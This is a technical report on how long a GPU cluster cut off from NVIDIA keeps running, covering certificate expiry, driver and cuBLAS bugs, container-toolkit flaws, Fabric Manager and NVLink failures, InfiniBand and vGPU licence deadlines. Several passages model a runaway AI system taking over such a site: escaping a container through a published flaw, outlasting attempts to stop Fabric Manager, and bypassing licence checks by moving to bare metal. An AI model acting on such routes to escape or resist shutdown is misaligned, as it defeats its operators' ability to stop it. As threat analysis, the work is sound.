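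Expired **Kubernetes** certificates can interrupt a frozen site much sooner. Kubernetes is an open-source system that decides which containers run on which servers. The reference machine can run without it, but a site with dozens of servers would probably use it. Its parts use certificates to identify themselves to one another, and in clusters set up with the standard tool, kubeadm, most of these expire after one year.

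When a cluster's certificates expire, containers that are already running usually carry on, but administrators can no longer control the cluster. If a server restarts, it can't fetch the list of containers it should run, so the model doesn't start again. An administrator who doesn't know the system well could easily mistake this for a GPU fault.

The certificates in a Kubernetes cluster set up with kubeadm expire after a year unless they are renewed. Kubeadm renews them whenever someone upgrades the cluster, so many administrators who upgrade every few months never have to think about it. On a frozen site nobody upgrades the cluster, so someone has to remember to renew them. The site can do this without outside help because it holds the key that signs the certificates. One kubeadm command renews them all, after which the administrator restarts the cluster's central programs. The master certificate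 lasts ten years by default.

The site's mirror registry, its internal store of containers, normally has a certificate too, and servers may be unable to fetch containers from it after the certificate expires. Programs also reject valid certificates if a server's clock battery fails and its date falls back several years, because the certificates' start dates then appear to be in the future. An isolated site therefore needs its own time server.

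The site can renew all these internal certificates because it issued them. With a vGPU licence, only NVIDIA can supply a new one.

### Errors that come to light later

The bugs in a frozen stack don't get worse with time, but its owners stop hearing about them. This matters most when a bug produces wrong answers without any error message.

According to NVIDIA's *Version 535.216.03 (Linux)* (2024), the H100 had a bug in which certain ordinary operations, such as reloading the driver, could leave the GPU in an invalid state. Some instructions then ran 7 to 10% faster, at a clock speed the chip didn't support, and could give wrong results. Libraries such as cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, used these instructions.

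The fault had been in every driver since the H100's launch, so a site that froze its software early would have it permanently. Staff who knew about the problem could clear the invalid state by resetting the GPU. But customers who used MIG, which divides one GPU into several smaller ones, had no workaround and needed the new driver.

The libraries in the container can have similar errors. CUDA 13.1 came out in December 2025, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* describe some of the cuBLAS fixes in its second update as critical. Without them, certain matrix multiplications could give incorrect results, hang or access invalid memory. A site can get these fixes without a new driver, but it needs a new container.

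Sometimes changing a setting is enough to fix a fault. On servers with certain Intel processors, GPUs of the Ada generation and older could corrupt data when one GPU copied memory directly to another without NVLink. NVIDIA traces this to the order in which the copied data arrived, and drivers from R525 onwards turn off the option that causes it. Inside a virtual machine, the driver may not detect that this is necessary, but the administrator can turn the option off with a single command. The release notes also show a test program that revealed the fault at once by copying data between GPUs and comparing the result with the original.

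An isolated site could run tests like this after every restart. It could also run a set of prompts with known answers through its model every week. Neither method would catch every error, but if the model suddenly gave different answers on one server, the staff would at least know which GPUs to reset first.

Which release a site freezes also matters, because the first release of a branch has had the least testing by customers, while a late release of a long-term branch contains years of fixes. A site that expects to lose contact with NVIDIA would do better with the latest R580 release than with a newer branch released last month.

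### Security holes in a closed room

A site that gets no patches keeps every security hole that researchers publish after the cut-off. How much each one matters depends on whether an attacker could reach it.

Many driver flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. NVIDIA's July 2025 driver 535.261.03 fixed two flaws, CVE-2025-23279 and CVE-2025-23286, according to a changelog from Debian, a Linux distribution. The first could let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers through a flaw in the driver installer. Nobody runs the installer on a frozen server, so this flaw hardly matters there. The second could let a program read memory it shouldn't have access to. This matters on a machine that several teams share, but much less on one that runs a single model for a single team.

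Connected sites also run software with known flaws for a while. Debian's own package with these fixes is dated December 2025, five months after NVIDIA released them.

Flaws in the software that runs containers are more serious, because an isolated site brings in containers from outside. In July 2025, the security company Wiz published CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPUs. A container built from a three-line file could make the toolkit load the attacker's code with full control of the server. The attack works without a connection to the server once someone starts the container, which may have arrived on a disk through the site's normal procedure.

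NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. A site that couldn't get this version could turn off the faulty step, which runs as each container starts. But that step also sets up the forward compatibility libraries for containers that include them, so a site that turns it off has to make those libraries available another way, or it may be unable to run containers built for a newer CUDA.

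Model files can be dangerous too, because some older formats can run code when a program opens the file, and some models come with their own Python programs. Newer formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and descriptions of them. A closed site can reduce its risk a good deal by accepting only these formats and building its own containers from source code its staff have checked.

A site's engineers can make some repairs themselves. When NVIDIA publishes a fix to its open kernel modules, they can copy the change into their own version. Linux patches come from the distribution, so they may still be available after NVIDIA has gone, but they can break the GPU software. NVIDIA reports that on one version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, a newer kernel stopped Fabric Manager from starting because the network driver package lacked a required module. The older kernel did not have this problem.

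The same holes could both help and hinder people trying to stop an AI system that has taken over a site. A capable system could use a published flaw, such as the one Wiz found, to escape its container and control the whole server, and cutting the site off from NVIDIA would stop its operators from getting the patch. The cut-off would also leave the site open to outsiders trying to break in and regain control, but they would still need a way to reach the machines, and the site could keep running its model while they looked for one.

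## What happens when the software that links the GPUs fails?

The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro fill the memory of nearly five of the reference machine's eight GPUs, so the machine can't run the model unless the GPUs can communicate. The GPUs exchange data through the NVSwitch chips, which two NVIDIA programs have to configure after every restart. A site that has lost contact with NVIDIA can keep using its stored copies of both programs, but its staff have to deal with any failures themselves.

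### What Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager do

An NVSwitch forwards data between GPUs according to a routing table. On servers with A100 or H100 GPUs, Fabric Manager fills in this table. On servers of every generation, it also configures routing on the GPUs, works with the driver to initialise them, and monitors the links for errors. NVIDIA calls the resulting network of GPUs and switches a fabric.

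Before a link can carry data, the chips at its two ends have to set up how they signal to each other, a process called training. On A100 and older servers, Fabric Manager runs this process. Since the H100, the chips have trained their links without it, according to the 2025 edition of NVIDIA's guide. Each GPU still has to register with the fabric before it can use the links, and CUDA programs wait for the GPUs to finish registering.

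For the B200 generation, NVIDIA reused part of the design of its InfiniBand switches in its NVSwitches. InfiniBand is a fast type of network that connects servers. The NVLink Subnet Manager comes from the software that manages the InfiniBand switches. It finds out which chips are connected, gives each port an address, works out the routes and writes them into the NVSwitches. Its default log file is called opensm.log, presumably after OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager for InfiniBand.

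On A100 and H100 servers, Linux lists each NVSwitch as a separate device. On a B200 board, both programs reach the switches through a ConnectX-7, a chip that NVIDIA also uses in network cards. A B200 server therefore needs an InfiniBand driver and two InfiniBand packages, even if the site has no InfiniBand network. This is why a missing network module on Red Hat's system stopped Fabric Manager from starting. Someone collecting software for an air-gapped room could easily leave these packages out, because their names don't suggest a connection to GPUs.

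### Everything happens inside the server

NVIDIA's guide describes only local connections for both programs. On A100 and H100 servers, Fabric Manager sends its internal messages by default to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. On a B200, the two programs use a local file instead. Fabric Manager accepts commands only from programs on the same machine by default, but administrators who divide a server among several customers can let other machines send them too.

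One line in the service file could still cause trouble in an isolated room, because it makes Linux reach a start-up stage called "network-online" before starting Fabric Manager. This stage concerns the server's own network connection, so a local network without internet access should be enough. If a server has no network cable, Linux may wait until a time limit runs out. Most distributions then carry on, but staff can check by unplugging the network cables and restarting the server.

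Fabric Manager has little to do after start-up. In a status report that DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* gives as an example, the program had been running for ten days and had used less than four minutes of processor time. (Droplets are the virtual machines that DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, rents out.)

### Fabric Manager doesn't start

If Fabric Manager isn't running when someone launches a model, CUDA fails with error 802, "system not yet initialized". In DigitalOcean's example, PyTorch got this error when it tried to count the GPUs, along with a separate warning that GPU functions would not be available.

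The GPUs may still look healthy. The nvidia-smi tool lists all eight, and the problem appears only in its detailed report, where each GPU's "Fabric" entry is "In Progress" instead of "Completed".

On an HGX server, the installer installs Fabric Manager's service file, but the administrator has to start the service and enable it so that Linux starts it at every boot. If the administrator only starts it, the model runs normally until the first power cut, then fails with error 802 when the server restarts.

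Staff can fix the failure without outside help. They start the service, which took four seconds in DigitalOcean's example. If the error persists, they reset the GPUs, restart Fabric Manager and finally reboot the server.

### Fabric Manager and the driver don't match

Even a small difference between the driver and Fabric Manager versions can make Fabric Manager's start-up check fail. In one of DigitalOcean's examples, the driver was version 535.216.01 and Fabric Manager was 535.230.02, from the same branch. The service stopped within a second, after logging both version numbers and a message to install a matching driver.

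The Fabric Manager and driver versions often end up mismatched when someone updates the packages without restarting the server. The new Fabric Manager is on the disk, but the old driver is still in memory. If the update included both programs, a reboot should fix the problem. Otherwise, the administrator has to update the driver or go back to an older Fabric Manager.

DigitalOcean's rollback instructions involve installing the old package from NVIDIA's online repository, which an isolated site can't reach. The site therefore needs a stored copy of Fabric Manager for every driver version it keeps, including old versions it might return to.

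Ubuntu's automatic updates can cause a mismatch without anyone noticing, and DigitalOcean explains how to turn them off. Isolation alone doesn't prevent this, because servers at a site that runs its own mirror of the Linux repositories may install new packages from it overnight.

### Fabric Manager stops while a model is running

On A100 servers, the ABORT_CUDA_JOBS_ON_FM_EXIT setting controls what happens if Fabric Manager stops during a job. The default, 1, ends every CUDA program on the machine. If an administrator changes it to 0, running programs continue, but no new ones can start.

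The setting has no effect on the H100 and later generations. Running programs carry on, and new ones normally fail to start. NVIDIA describes an exception for H100 servers in persistence mode, which keeps the driver attached to the GPUs when no program is using them. In that mode, new programs can start without Fabric Manager until someone resets the GPUs.

The log can mislead an administrator on this point. In *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, zjeff posted a log from January 2026 that includes the line "Abort CUDA jobs when FM exits = 1". The device numbers in the post match NVIDIA's example for the H100's switches, so the setting does nothing on that machine.

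If Fabric Manager failed on the reference machine and nobody could repair it, the model would probably keep producing text. But a B200 without the 26.03.1 firmware needs a GPU reset every two months, and NVIDIA's reset procedure for H100 and later servers includes restarting Fabric Manager. Without a working copy of Fabric Manager, the site would have to either reset the GPUs, which would stop the model, or leave them running until the firmware fault eventually hangs them.

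If someone tried to shut down a B200 server from an administrator's account by stopping Fabric Manager, the model would keep running. They would also have to end the model's process or reset the GPUs, and then keep Fabric Manager from starting again.

On servers that divide their GPUs among virtual machines, Fabric Manager can run in a small virtual machine of its own. If it stops, the other virtual machines keep exchanging data over NVLink, because the switches keep their configuration. The documented way to recover is for the administrator to start Fabric Manager with a "restart" option and then give it a list of the GPU groups in use. If the list doesn't arrive within 60 seconds, Fabric Manager exits again.

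NVIDIA advises against leaving virtual machines without Fabric Manager for long, because the links aren't monitored for errors while it is down. H100 and later GPUs can also send requests to Fabric Manager to adjust the switches during a job, for a feature called NVLink SHARP. Programs that use this feature could therefore have problems that others don't when Fabric Manager fails.

### A switch chip is missing at start-up

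Fabric Manager checks the switches each time it starts. If one has failed, the result depends on the generation of the server and, for the A100, on the administrator's settings:

| Setting | Default | A100 servers | H100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVSWITCH_FAILURE_MODE (a switch has failed) | 0 | 0: Fabric Manager exits and no CUDA program can start. 1: Fabric Manager turns off the failed switch and the GPUs use the others. | No effect. CUDA programs fail to start. |
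| ACCESS_LINK_FAILURE_MODE (a link between a GPU and a switch has failed) | 0 | 0: the GPU can't exchange data with others over NVLink. 1: Fabric Manager turns off the switch at the other end. | No effect. nvidia-smi shows the link as inactive. |
| TRUNK_LINK_FAILURE_MODE (a link between two GPU boards has failed) | 0 | 0: Fabric Manager exits. 1: Fabric Manager turns off the switches at both ends. | No effect, because these servers have only one GPU board. |

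An A100 board has six switches, and each GPU has two links to each of them. If Fabric Manager turns off one switch, ten of each GPU's twelve links still work, so the GPUs exchange data at 5/6 of the normal speed. If a second switch fails, Fabric Manager exits, as it would under the default setting.

This reduced mode is off by default. Unless an A100 site changes the setting to 1, a single failed switch will stop the whole server at its next restart. The setting is in a text file on the server, so staff can change it at any time, even after a cut-off.

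A B200 board has two switches, so if one failed, half of each GPU's links would still work. But NVIDIA offers the reduced mode only for A100 systems. The B200 also lacks the A100's option of telling the driver to ignore a faulty switch. The reference machine would therefore probably fail with error 802. The ConnectX-7 is another single point of failure, because Fabric Manager can't configure the switches without it.

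If the administrator sets another option, FM_STAY_RESIDENT_ON_FAILURES, to 1, Fabric Manager stays in memory after a failure, but CUDA programs still can't start.

Failures during a job don't trigger any of the reduced modes. On A100 and H100 servers, a serious fault on a link between a GPU and a switch ends the programs on that GPU, and the administrator has to reset it and every other GPU working on the same job. If the fault is permanent, it will reappear when Fabric Manager next starts. On the B200, switch errors no longer appear in the Linux log. NVIDIA's monitoring tool, Data Center GPU Manager, collects them instead, so a site needs that tool to find a failing switch.

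Software can also make healthy switches look broken. In zjeff's case, all four switches failed to initialise inside a virtual machine that used Intel's TDX technology to protect its memory. Hard reboots didn't help, but the same problem occurred on servers from several vendors, which suggests a configuration error rather than four dead chips. Someone on the forum asked which GPU generation it was, because Fabric Manager's role in these protected virtual machines differs between generations. Staff at an isolated site couldn't ask on a forum, and might waste a spare board trying to fix a problem like this.

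### A GPU is missing at start-up

Losing a GPU does less damage than losing a switch. If a GPU doesn't initialise, Fabric Manager ignores it and connects the others.

Seven B200s have about 1,250 gigabytes of memory, so the 865 gigabytes of DeepSeek weights would still fit. The staff would have to launch vLLM differently, because the recipe splits the model into eight equal shares. vLLM can also put a different group of layers on each GPU, which doesn't require an even number of GPUs. The model would probably run more slowly this way, and staff should test the arrangement before they need it.

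A GPU that works intermittently causes more trouble, since it may pass the start-up check and then crash a job an hour later. The administrator can exclude it by adding its unique identifier (UUID) to a driver settings file and restarting the server. NVIDIA recommends this for problems such as uncorrectable memory errors or a GPU that keeps disappearing from the server's list of devices. The UUID identifies the GPU rather than its position on the board, so a replacement works without changing the file.

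### What works without the fabric

A single GPU doesn't need NVLink. NVIDIA documents a setup in which a B200 server runs eight virtual machines with one GPU each. These virtual machines get no switches and don't need to run Fabric Manager, since only virtual machines with more than one GPU need it. The software that runs the virtual machines has to disable the GPUs' NVLinks first.

Outside virtual machines, NVIDIA's account is less clear. According to the 2025 guide, a GPU that fails to register with the fabric can still do work that doesn't involve other GPUs. Yet DigitalOcean's users got error 802 before their programs had chosen any GPU. This is probably because CUDA keeps returning the error while registration is "In Progress", and a GPU can be used on its own only after registration has failed or someone has turned off its links.

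With the links off, the reference machine could run eight copies of a smaller model, each fitting in one GPU's 179 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need another way to move data between GPUs. NVIDIA's communication libraries can use PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of the server, according to NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025). PCIe is roughly a fourteenth as fast as a B200's NVLinks, so the model might run, but much more slowly.

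### Racks with 72 GPUs

In NVIDIA's largest Blackwell systems, the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a rack, so each can exchange data directly with any other. The rack has eighteen compute trays, each with four GPUs and two Grace processors, and nine switch trays.

In these racks, Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager run on the switch trays instead of the compute trays. Each switch tray is a small computer with its own operating system, NVOS, which NVIDIA installs at the factory. The NVOS image includes both programs, the NMX-Controller that manages them, and the switch firmware, so a site has no separate packages to collect for the switch trays.

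The controller normally runs on one switch tray, the "leader switch", according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. Another NVIDIA document lists it as running on every switch tray, probably because each tray has a copy. The *MNNVL User Guide* lists "NMX-Controller on Multiple Trays" as a troubleshooting topic, which suggests that only one copy should be active at a time.

The leader is the obvious single point of failure. If it failed during a job, the other switches would probably keep forwarding data, as they do on smaller servers when Fabric Manager stops, but a GPU that restarted might not be able to rejoin the fabric. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB200 rack list "Software High availability" as a feature but don't explain whether another tray takes over automatically.

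Staff may be able to replace the leader by hand, because NVOS has commands for starting and stopping the controller on a tray. They should try this by switching off the leader during a test job and timing the recovery, while they can still ask NVIDIA for help.

A GB300 rack's hardware could tolerate the loss of a switch tray. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, each tray has two switch chips, and every GPU has one link to each of the rack's eighteen chips. Without one tray, a GPU would still have sixteen of its eighteen links, or 8/9 of its link bandwidth. Whether the rack can start and run in that state depends on the software, and the B200 shows that having spare links doesn't guarantee that a system can run with fewer.

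The compute trays need one more program, called IMEX, which lets a GPU in one tray use the memory of a GPU in another. The data travels over NVLink, but the copies of IMEX coordinate over an ordinary Ethernet network inside the site. Each tray has a file listing the others' addresses, and all the trays must be able to reach one another. A broken Ethernet switch could therefore interrupt a job that sends none of its data over Ethernet. A single server like the reference machine doesn't need IMEX.

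IMEX is also harder to obtain than Fabric Manager. In the 2025 guide, NVIDIA told customers to contact it for the Blackwell driver and the IMEX packages. A site needs to obtain these only once, but it has to do so before a cut-off.

None of this requires a connection to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's manual for the switches, once someone has started the controller, NVOS restarts it at every boot, and its settings survive reboots and upgrades. A factory reset erases the settings, so staff need their own record of them. A site can also manage its racks from a central program, which opens the connection to the controller, as NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* explains. That connection can use certificates, which the site would have to renew.

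A switch chip can also develop a fault that NVOS can't clear. NVOS first restarts the chips and then reboots the tray, twice if necessary. If the fault remains, NVOS starts with all the tray's ports off so that engineers can read the logs, according to NVIDIA. In the InfiniBand version of these instructions, NVIDIA suggests rebooting once more by hand and then contacting its support team. An isolated site would need a spare tray at that point. Its staff should check which version of NVOS the spare has, because it may have left the factory years before or after the others.

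### InfiniBand networks

Sites that train large models, or run one model across many servers, also need a network between the servers. Many use InfiniBand, which needs a subnet manager too. A newly connected InfiniBand port can't carry ordinary data until the subnet manager has given it an address and added it to the switches' forwarding tables.

If the subnet manager stops, existing traffic continues because the switches already have their routing tables. But a server that reboots can't rejoin the network, and nothing calculates a new route around a broken cable. Reboots and cable faults happen often in a large cluster, so it would shrink steadily until someone restarted the subnet manager.

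The failure of a subnet manager is easier to guard against than the failure of Fabric Manager. The InfiniBand standard allows several subnet managers on one network, with one in charge and the others on standby. If the active one stops answering, a standby takes over. The subnet manager can run on a switch or on an ordinary server, so a site can put copies on two or three different machines.

A site can also avoid depending on NVIDIA for this program. OpenSM is open source, comes with many Linux distributions and runs on any server with an InfiniBand card. NVIDIA sells UFM, a licensed product for managing large InfiniBand networks, but a site can run a basic network with OpenSM alone.

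The switches still depend on NVIDIA's firmware and operating system. An InfiniBand switch that runs NVOS stores two system images, so if an update goes wrong, the administrator can start the switch from the old one without downloading anything.

Some faults, however, need a new software image. In one that NVIDIA describes, the switch's internal disk stops responding while the network keeps carrying data. Staff might therefore not notice the fault until they reboot the switch, which might then fail to start. In NVIDIA's sample log, the disk stopped responding after about 32 days of uptime. NVIDIA delivers the repair as firmware in an NVOS update, which a site cut off from the company might not have.

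## What stops when a licence cannot be renewed?

A GPU server with working hardware and no missing files can still stop if its software needs a licence and the licence runs out. On NVIDIA hardware, the main example is vGPU, software that shares a GPU among virtual machines (VMs), which are computers simulated in software.

The reference machine doesn't use vGPU, but a site that wants several teams to share one expensive server may well choose it. The site can keep a copy of the driver for ever, but the licence expires and only NVIDIA can extend it.

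### Which licences the software checks

NVIDIA enforces some licences through software and others only through its end-user licence agreement, the contract a customer accepts along with the product. With software enforcement, the driver requests a licence and restricts the GPU if it doesn't receive one. If a licence is enforced only by contract, the driver doesn't request one, so the GPU works normally even though a customer without a licence is breaking the contract.

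NVIDIA's licensing guide for vGPU release 20 covers three graphics licences: vWS for professional workstations, vPC for office desktops and vApps for individual applications. NVIDIA's *Licensing* page for its AI Enterprise subscription covers vGPU for Compute, the version for AI and other calculation.

| Use of the GPU | Licence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA vGPU, graphics | vWS, vPC or vApps | Software |
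| NVIDIA vGPU for Compute | AI Enterprise | Software |
| Whole GPU, workstation graphics | vWS | Software |
| Whole GPU, ordinary PC applications | vApps | Contract only |

Administrators can't always use nvidia-smi to check whether they have a licence. Where a licence is required only by contract, the tool reports the product as licensed even though the machine has never obtained one.

Ordinary CUDA programs run without a licence check on a data-centre GPU in a "bare-metal" server, meaning one without VMs, because NVIDIA requires a licence server for AI work only when customers use the vGPU for Compute drivers in AI Enterprise. NVIDIA's guide does require a vWS licence for a physical GPU in a bare-metal Linux server, but the guide is about graphics products, and the reference machine does no graphics.

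### What a vGPU does without a licence

A VM with a vGPU starts at full speed even without a licence. The driver requests one at start-up and keeps trying if the request fails. In a sample log from NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16, a VM that couldn't reach its licence server retried every 12 to 18 seconds and got a licence just over a minute after its first attempt.

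If the VM still has no licence after 20 minutes, release 16 slows down its CUDA programs and limits graphics to 15 frames a second. After 24 hours, every CUDA call fails and graphics drop to three frames a second. A language model on a GPU needs CUDA for every token, so it would stop producing text within a day.

NVIDIA keeps both deadlines in the release 20 guide but states only that performance falls after 20 minutes and falls further after 24 hours. NVIDIA's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026), a known-issue note for the same release, explains that Luxmark, a benchmark program, crashes on an unlicensed vGPU because NVIDIA disables CUDA there. NVIDIA still lists the crash as a known issue in release 21, the current release, so CUDA probably stops in that release too.

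vGPU for Compute slows down sooner, after 20 minutes without a licence. Its compute performance then drops to what NVIDIA calls "an idle level" until the VM gets a licence. NVIDIA gives no figure for this level, but an idle GPU normally runs at a small fraction of its full clock speed, so a large model would probably be too slow to use.

| Time since an unlicensed VM started | Release 16 | Release 20 | vGPU for Compute |
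|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | CUDA runs slowly | Reduced performance | Idle level |
| After 24 hours | CUDA calls fail | Reduced further, with CUDA disabled | Idle level |

On one page, NVIDIA writes that AI Enterprise software "runs with or without a valid license server connection", which seems to contradict the last column. That page counts licences per CPU, while *Licensing* counts them per vGPU, so the page is probably older. NVIDIA may also have been referring to the rest of the AI Enterprise bundle, or have meant only that a slowed program still runs. A site planning for a cut-off should assume the stricter rule.

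The restrictions end as soon as the VM gets a licence. In release 16, programs that started while the GPU was restricted may need a restart before they can use all its features. If CUDA had stopped altogether, the staff would also have to restart vLLM and wait for the model to load.

### Where a VM gets its licence

NVIDIA offers three sources.

The **Cloud License Service** is a licence server that NVIDIA runs on the internet. Customers have nothing to install or maintain, but every VM needs a network path to NVIDIA, directly or through a proxy. Only NVIDIA can manage the server, and NVIDIA says customers can't restart it.

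The Delegated License Service runs at the customer's site, in a VM, in a container or on a physical server. In NVIDIA's tests, a small server with four virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory could handle about 32,000 client machines. The service has no connection to NVIDIA, so staff have to import the licences as a file.

In its instructions for air-gapped sites, NVIDIA describes this procedure:

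1. Staff put the new licence server into a "pre-registered" state, which they can't undo, and write down its identification number.
2. On a computer with internet access, they log in to NVIDIA's licensing website and enter that number.
3. They assign some of the licences they have bought to the server and download a file.
4. They carry the file into the isolated room and install it.

The website treats the registration as complete once it has issued the file, so staff can't download the first file again. If they lost the disk on the way to the server room, they would presumably have to ask NVIDIA for help.

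A site can link up to nine of these servers so that another takes over when the active one fails. If a site has only two and one fails, it has no spare until staff repair the failed server.

The last source is a **node-locked licence**, a file that staff install on the client machine. It needs no licence server or network connection. NVIDIA introduced it for vGPU in release 15.0, and vGPU for Compute accepts it too. It looks practical for a site with a few VMs but tedious for one with hundreds.

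A site that uses the cloud service can move to its own server, but only while it can still reach NVIDIA's website. It also has to give every VM a new "client configuration token", a small file that directs the VM to the right server. If GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for managing GPU software on Kubernetes, manages the drivers, rerunning its installer doesn't replace the old token. An administrator has to edit the settings by hand, and GPU Operator then redeploys the driver one machine at a time, which probably means stopping the jobs on each.

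### Four expiry dates

A licence server lends a licence to a VM for a limited time. NVIDIA calls this loan a lease, and it is one of several things that can expire.

| What expires | How long it lasts | Who can renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The lease to one VM | One day by default in release 16; seven days for vGPU for Compute from NVIDIA's cloud | The licence server, automatically |
| The client configuration token | 12 years by default | The site, if it has its own licence server |
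| The licence file on the site's own server | Up to three years from download | NVIDIA |
| The entitlement, meaning the licences the customer has bought | Depends on the purchase | NVIDIA |

#### Leases

VMs renew their leases well before the leases expire. In NVIDIA's tests, each VM renewed after 15% of the lease had passed. If the licence server becomes unavailable, a VM on this schedule has 85% to 100% of its lease left, depending on when it last renewed. That is about 20 to 24 hours for a one-day lease and six to seven days for a seven-day lease.

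Release 16 lets an administrator set the lease from 10 minutes to 10,080 minutes (seven days). An isolated site has good reason to choose the maximum, which gives staff a week to repair a broken licence server.

A long lease, however, delays the release of a licence when a VM loses power, because a VM normally returns its licence as it shuts down. NVIDIA (2025) warns that the licences of such VMs stay checked out for seven days, and advises sites where this happens often to shorten the lease. A VM that restarts with the same network hardware address should match its old licence. If the address has changed, the server may treat it as a new machine and give it a second licence. A site with exactly as many licences as VMs could therefore run short after a power cut.

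#### Tokens

The token's expiry date rarely matters. Tokens lasted 30 days in the first version of NVIDIA's licensing system and six months in the next, but the default has been 12 years ever since. In version 4.0.0 an administrator can also create a token that never expires, although some older vGPU releases don't recognise it. Once a VM has checked its token, the token stays valid for as long as the VM exists, even through restarts. The expiry date could still cause problems if staff built new VMs from an old template.

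#### Licence files

The three-year limit on licence files is the important one for an isolated site. NVIDIA introduced it in version 3.4 of the licensing system and described it as a security improvement. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues*, vGPU release 18 and later can't get licences from an older server, and a site that upgrades its server also has to download a new file. So a site that wanted the new features or bug fixes in release 18 had to accept the three-year limit.

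The three years begin when someone downloads the file, so a file that goes unused for six months has two and a half years left. A site that replaced its file every six months would always have at least two and a half years left, as long as its entitlement lasted that long.

#### Entitlements

Even if a customer renews on time, a lease that a VM takes out on the last day of the old entitlement can fail to renew and then expire. Leases taken out before that day move to the new entitlement normally. NVIDIA advises customers to avoid new leases on the last day, and to contact its support team if the problem still occurs.

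NVIDIA can also retire the licensing system itself. It ended support for its previous licence server in July 2023. vGPU releases before 13.0 can't use the replacement, so customers on those releases had to upgrade their GPU software to keep a supported licence server.

### Why a wrong clock can block a licence

A lease or a licence file has an end date, so the software has to check the current date. If it relied only on the computer's clock, a customer could turn the clock back and keep using an expired licence. NVIDIA's licensing system guards against this by comparing the VM's clock with the licence server's.

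A VM can't get a licence if its clock and the licence server's differ by more than ten minutes, according to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026). A common cause is a machine that fails to adjust its clock when daylight saving time begins or ends. NVIDIA has marked the problem "Not a bug" because the check is working as intended. A VM may also fail to get a licence if someone sets its clock too far back, according to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting*.

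In an isolated room without its own time server, the computers' clocks drift apart. Suppose a VM's clock runs fast by 20 parts in a million, a typical error for the quartz crystals in computers. It gains

0.00002 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 seconds a day,

and reaches the ten-minute limit in a little under a year. If the licence server's clock ran slow by the same amount, the limit would arrive in about six months. The VMs would then stop getting licences, and the staff might search for a network fault because nothing else had changed.

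Isolated Windows VMs can also fail to get a licence if they lack root certificates. Windows needs these to confirm when NVIDIA signed its driver, and normally receives them through online updates. Without them, the driver doesn't create the folder for the licence token, as NVIDIA's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* explains. Creating the folder by hand doesn't fix the problem. A site has to bring in the missing certificates along with the driver.

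### A cut-off at a vGPU site

Suppose a site runs its models on vGPU for Compute and gets its licences from NVIDIA's cloud. At noon on a Monday, somebody cuts the site's internet connection.

The VMs run normally at first because each already has a licence. NVIDIA allows seven days before a disconnected VM starts to lose performance. If those seven days are the length of the lease, the VMs that had gone longest without renewing would slow down on Sunday morning and the rest by noon on Monday.

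A restart greatly shortens this time. If the power fails on Wednesday, the VMs can't get new licences when they start again, so they run unlicensed, with only 20 minutes at full speed. The site could lose the use of its models that afternoon, with five days left on its original licences. To prevent this, its staff would have to avoid restarting any VM, even for the GPU resets that a B200 without the 26.03.1 firmware needs every two months.

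With its own licence server, the same site would be unaffected on Monday and Wednesday, unless the server failed to start after the power cut. Its licences would last until the file or the entitlement expired, up to three years later. NVIDIA could not cancel them sooner over the network, because the server has no connection to the company.

A working site that gets its vGPU licences from the cloud would stop within about a week if the supplier refused to renew them or the site lost contact with the cloud service. None of the firmware, drivers or fabric software on the reference machine would stop it so soon. This could stop a runaway AI system only if the site used vGPU from the cloud service, which is unlikely for a very large model because it needs every GPU in the server to itself.

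The site's staff can also remove the vGPU software and run the model on bare metal, where CUDA doesn't check for a licence. They would need the ordinary data-centre driver, the matching Fabric Manager and the other packages the reference machine uses. A vGPU site doesn't otherwise need all of these, so staff would have to have stored them before the cut-off. An AI system with full control of the servers could do the same, but a licence check inside the chip, which some researchers have proposed, would be harder to bypass. People have also bypassed vGPU licence checks in the past, so the time limits may not stop someone determined to ignore them.

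### Programs that manage the cluster

Larger sites also use licensed software to schedule jobs, install operating systems and manage networks. Each of these products has its own licence dates, and some don't use the vGPU licence servers. NVIDIA excludes its network products (including UFM) and Bright (now called Base Command Manager) from both its cloud and on-site licence services. A site that has renewed its vGPU licence file could therefore still have an expired licence for its cluster manager.

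NVIDIA's guides to its licensing system don't describe what happens to these management products when their licences expire. The products' design gives a good idea of what should keep working, but a site ought to test this by letting a short trial licence run out on a few spare servers.

**NVIDIA AI Enterprise** is a subscription to a software bundle with support. NVIDIA requires a licence server only for vGPU for Compute. It says customers may count their other licences by any reliable method, which is consistent with those licences being enforced only by contract. If the subscription ended, the customer would lose support and access to new versions.

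**NIM** is a set of containers in the bundle, each packaging a model with the software to serve it. A NIM needs a key from NVIDIA to download its container and model files, but once the site has stored them, it can start without a connection. An expired key should therefore prevent new downloads without affecting the models already stored. A site can avoid this dependency by serving open-weight models with vLLM, as the reference machine does.

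**Run:ai**, which NVIDIA bought in 2024, decides which team's jobs get which GPUs on a Kubernetes cluster. Its scheduler runs inside the customer's cluster. The web interface and the settings for users and projects can be hosted there too, or in a cloud service. Customers of the cloud version would lose the web interface in a cut-off, but Kubernetes should keep running jobs that have already started. A licence check could block new jobs. NVIDIA has released the scheduler as open source, as KAI Scheduler, so a site with good engineers could keep sharing out its GPUs without a Run:ai licence.

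**Base Command Manager** installs and monitors the software on a cluster's servers from a central machine, the head node. Its licence covers a fixed number of servers. A separate scheduler, often the open-source program Slurm, runs the jobs, so they shouldn't end just because the manager's licence does. However, servers in these clusters usually start over the network with the head node's help. If an expired licence stopped the head node from doing this, each server that restarted could drop out of the cluster.

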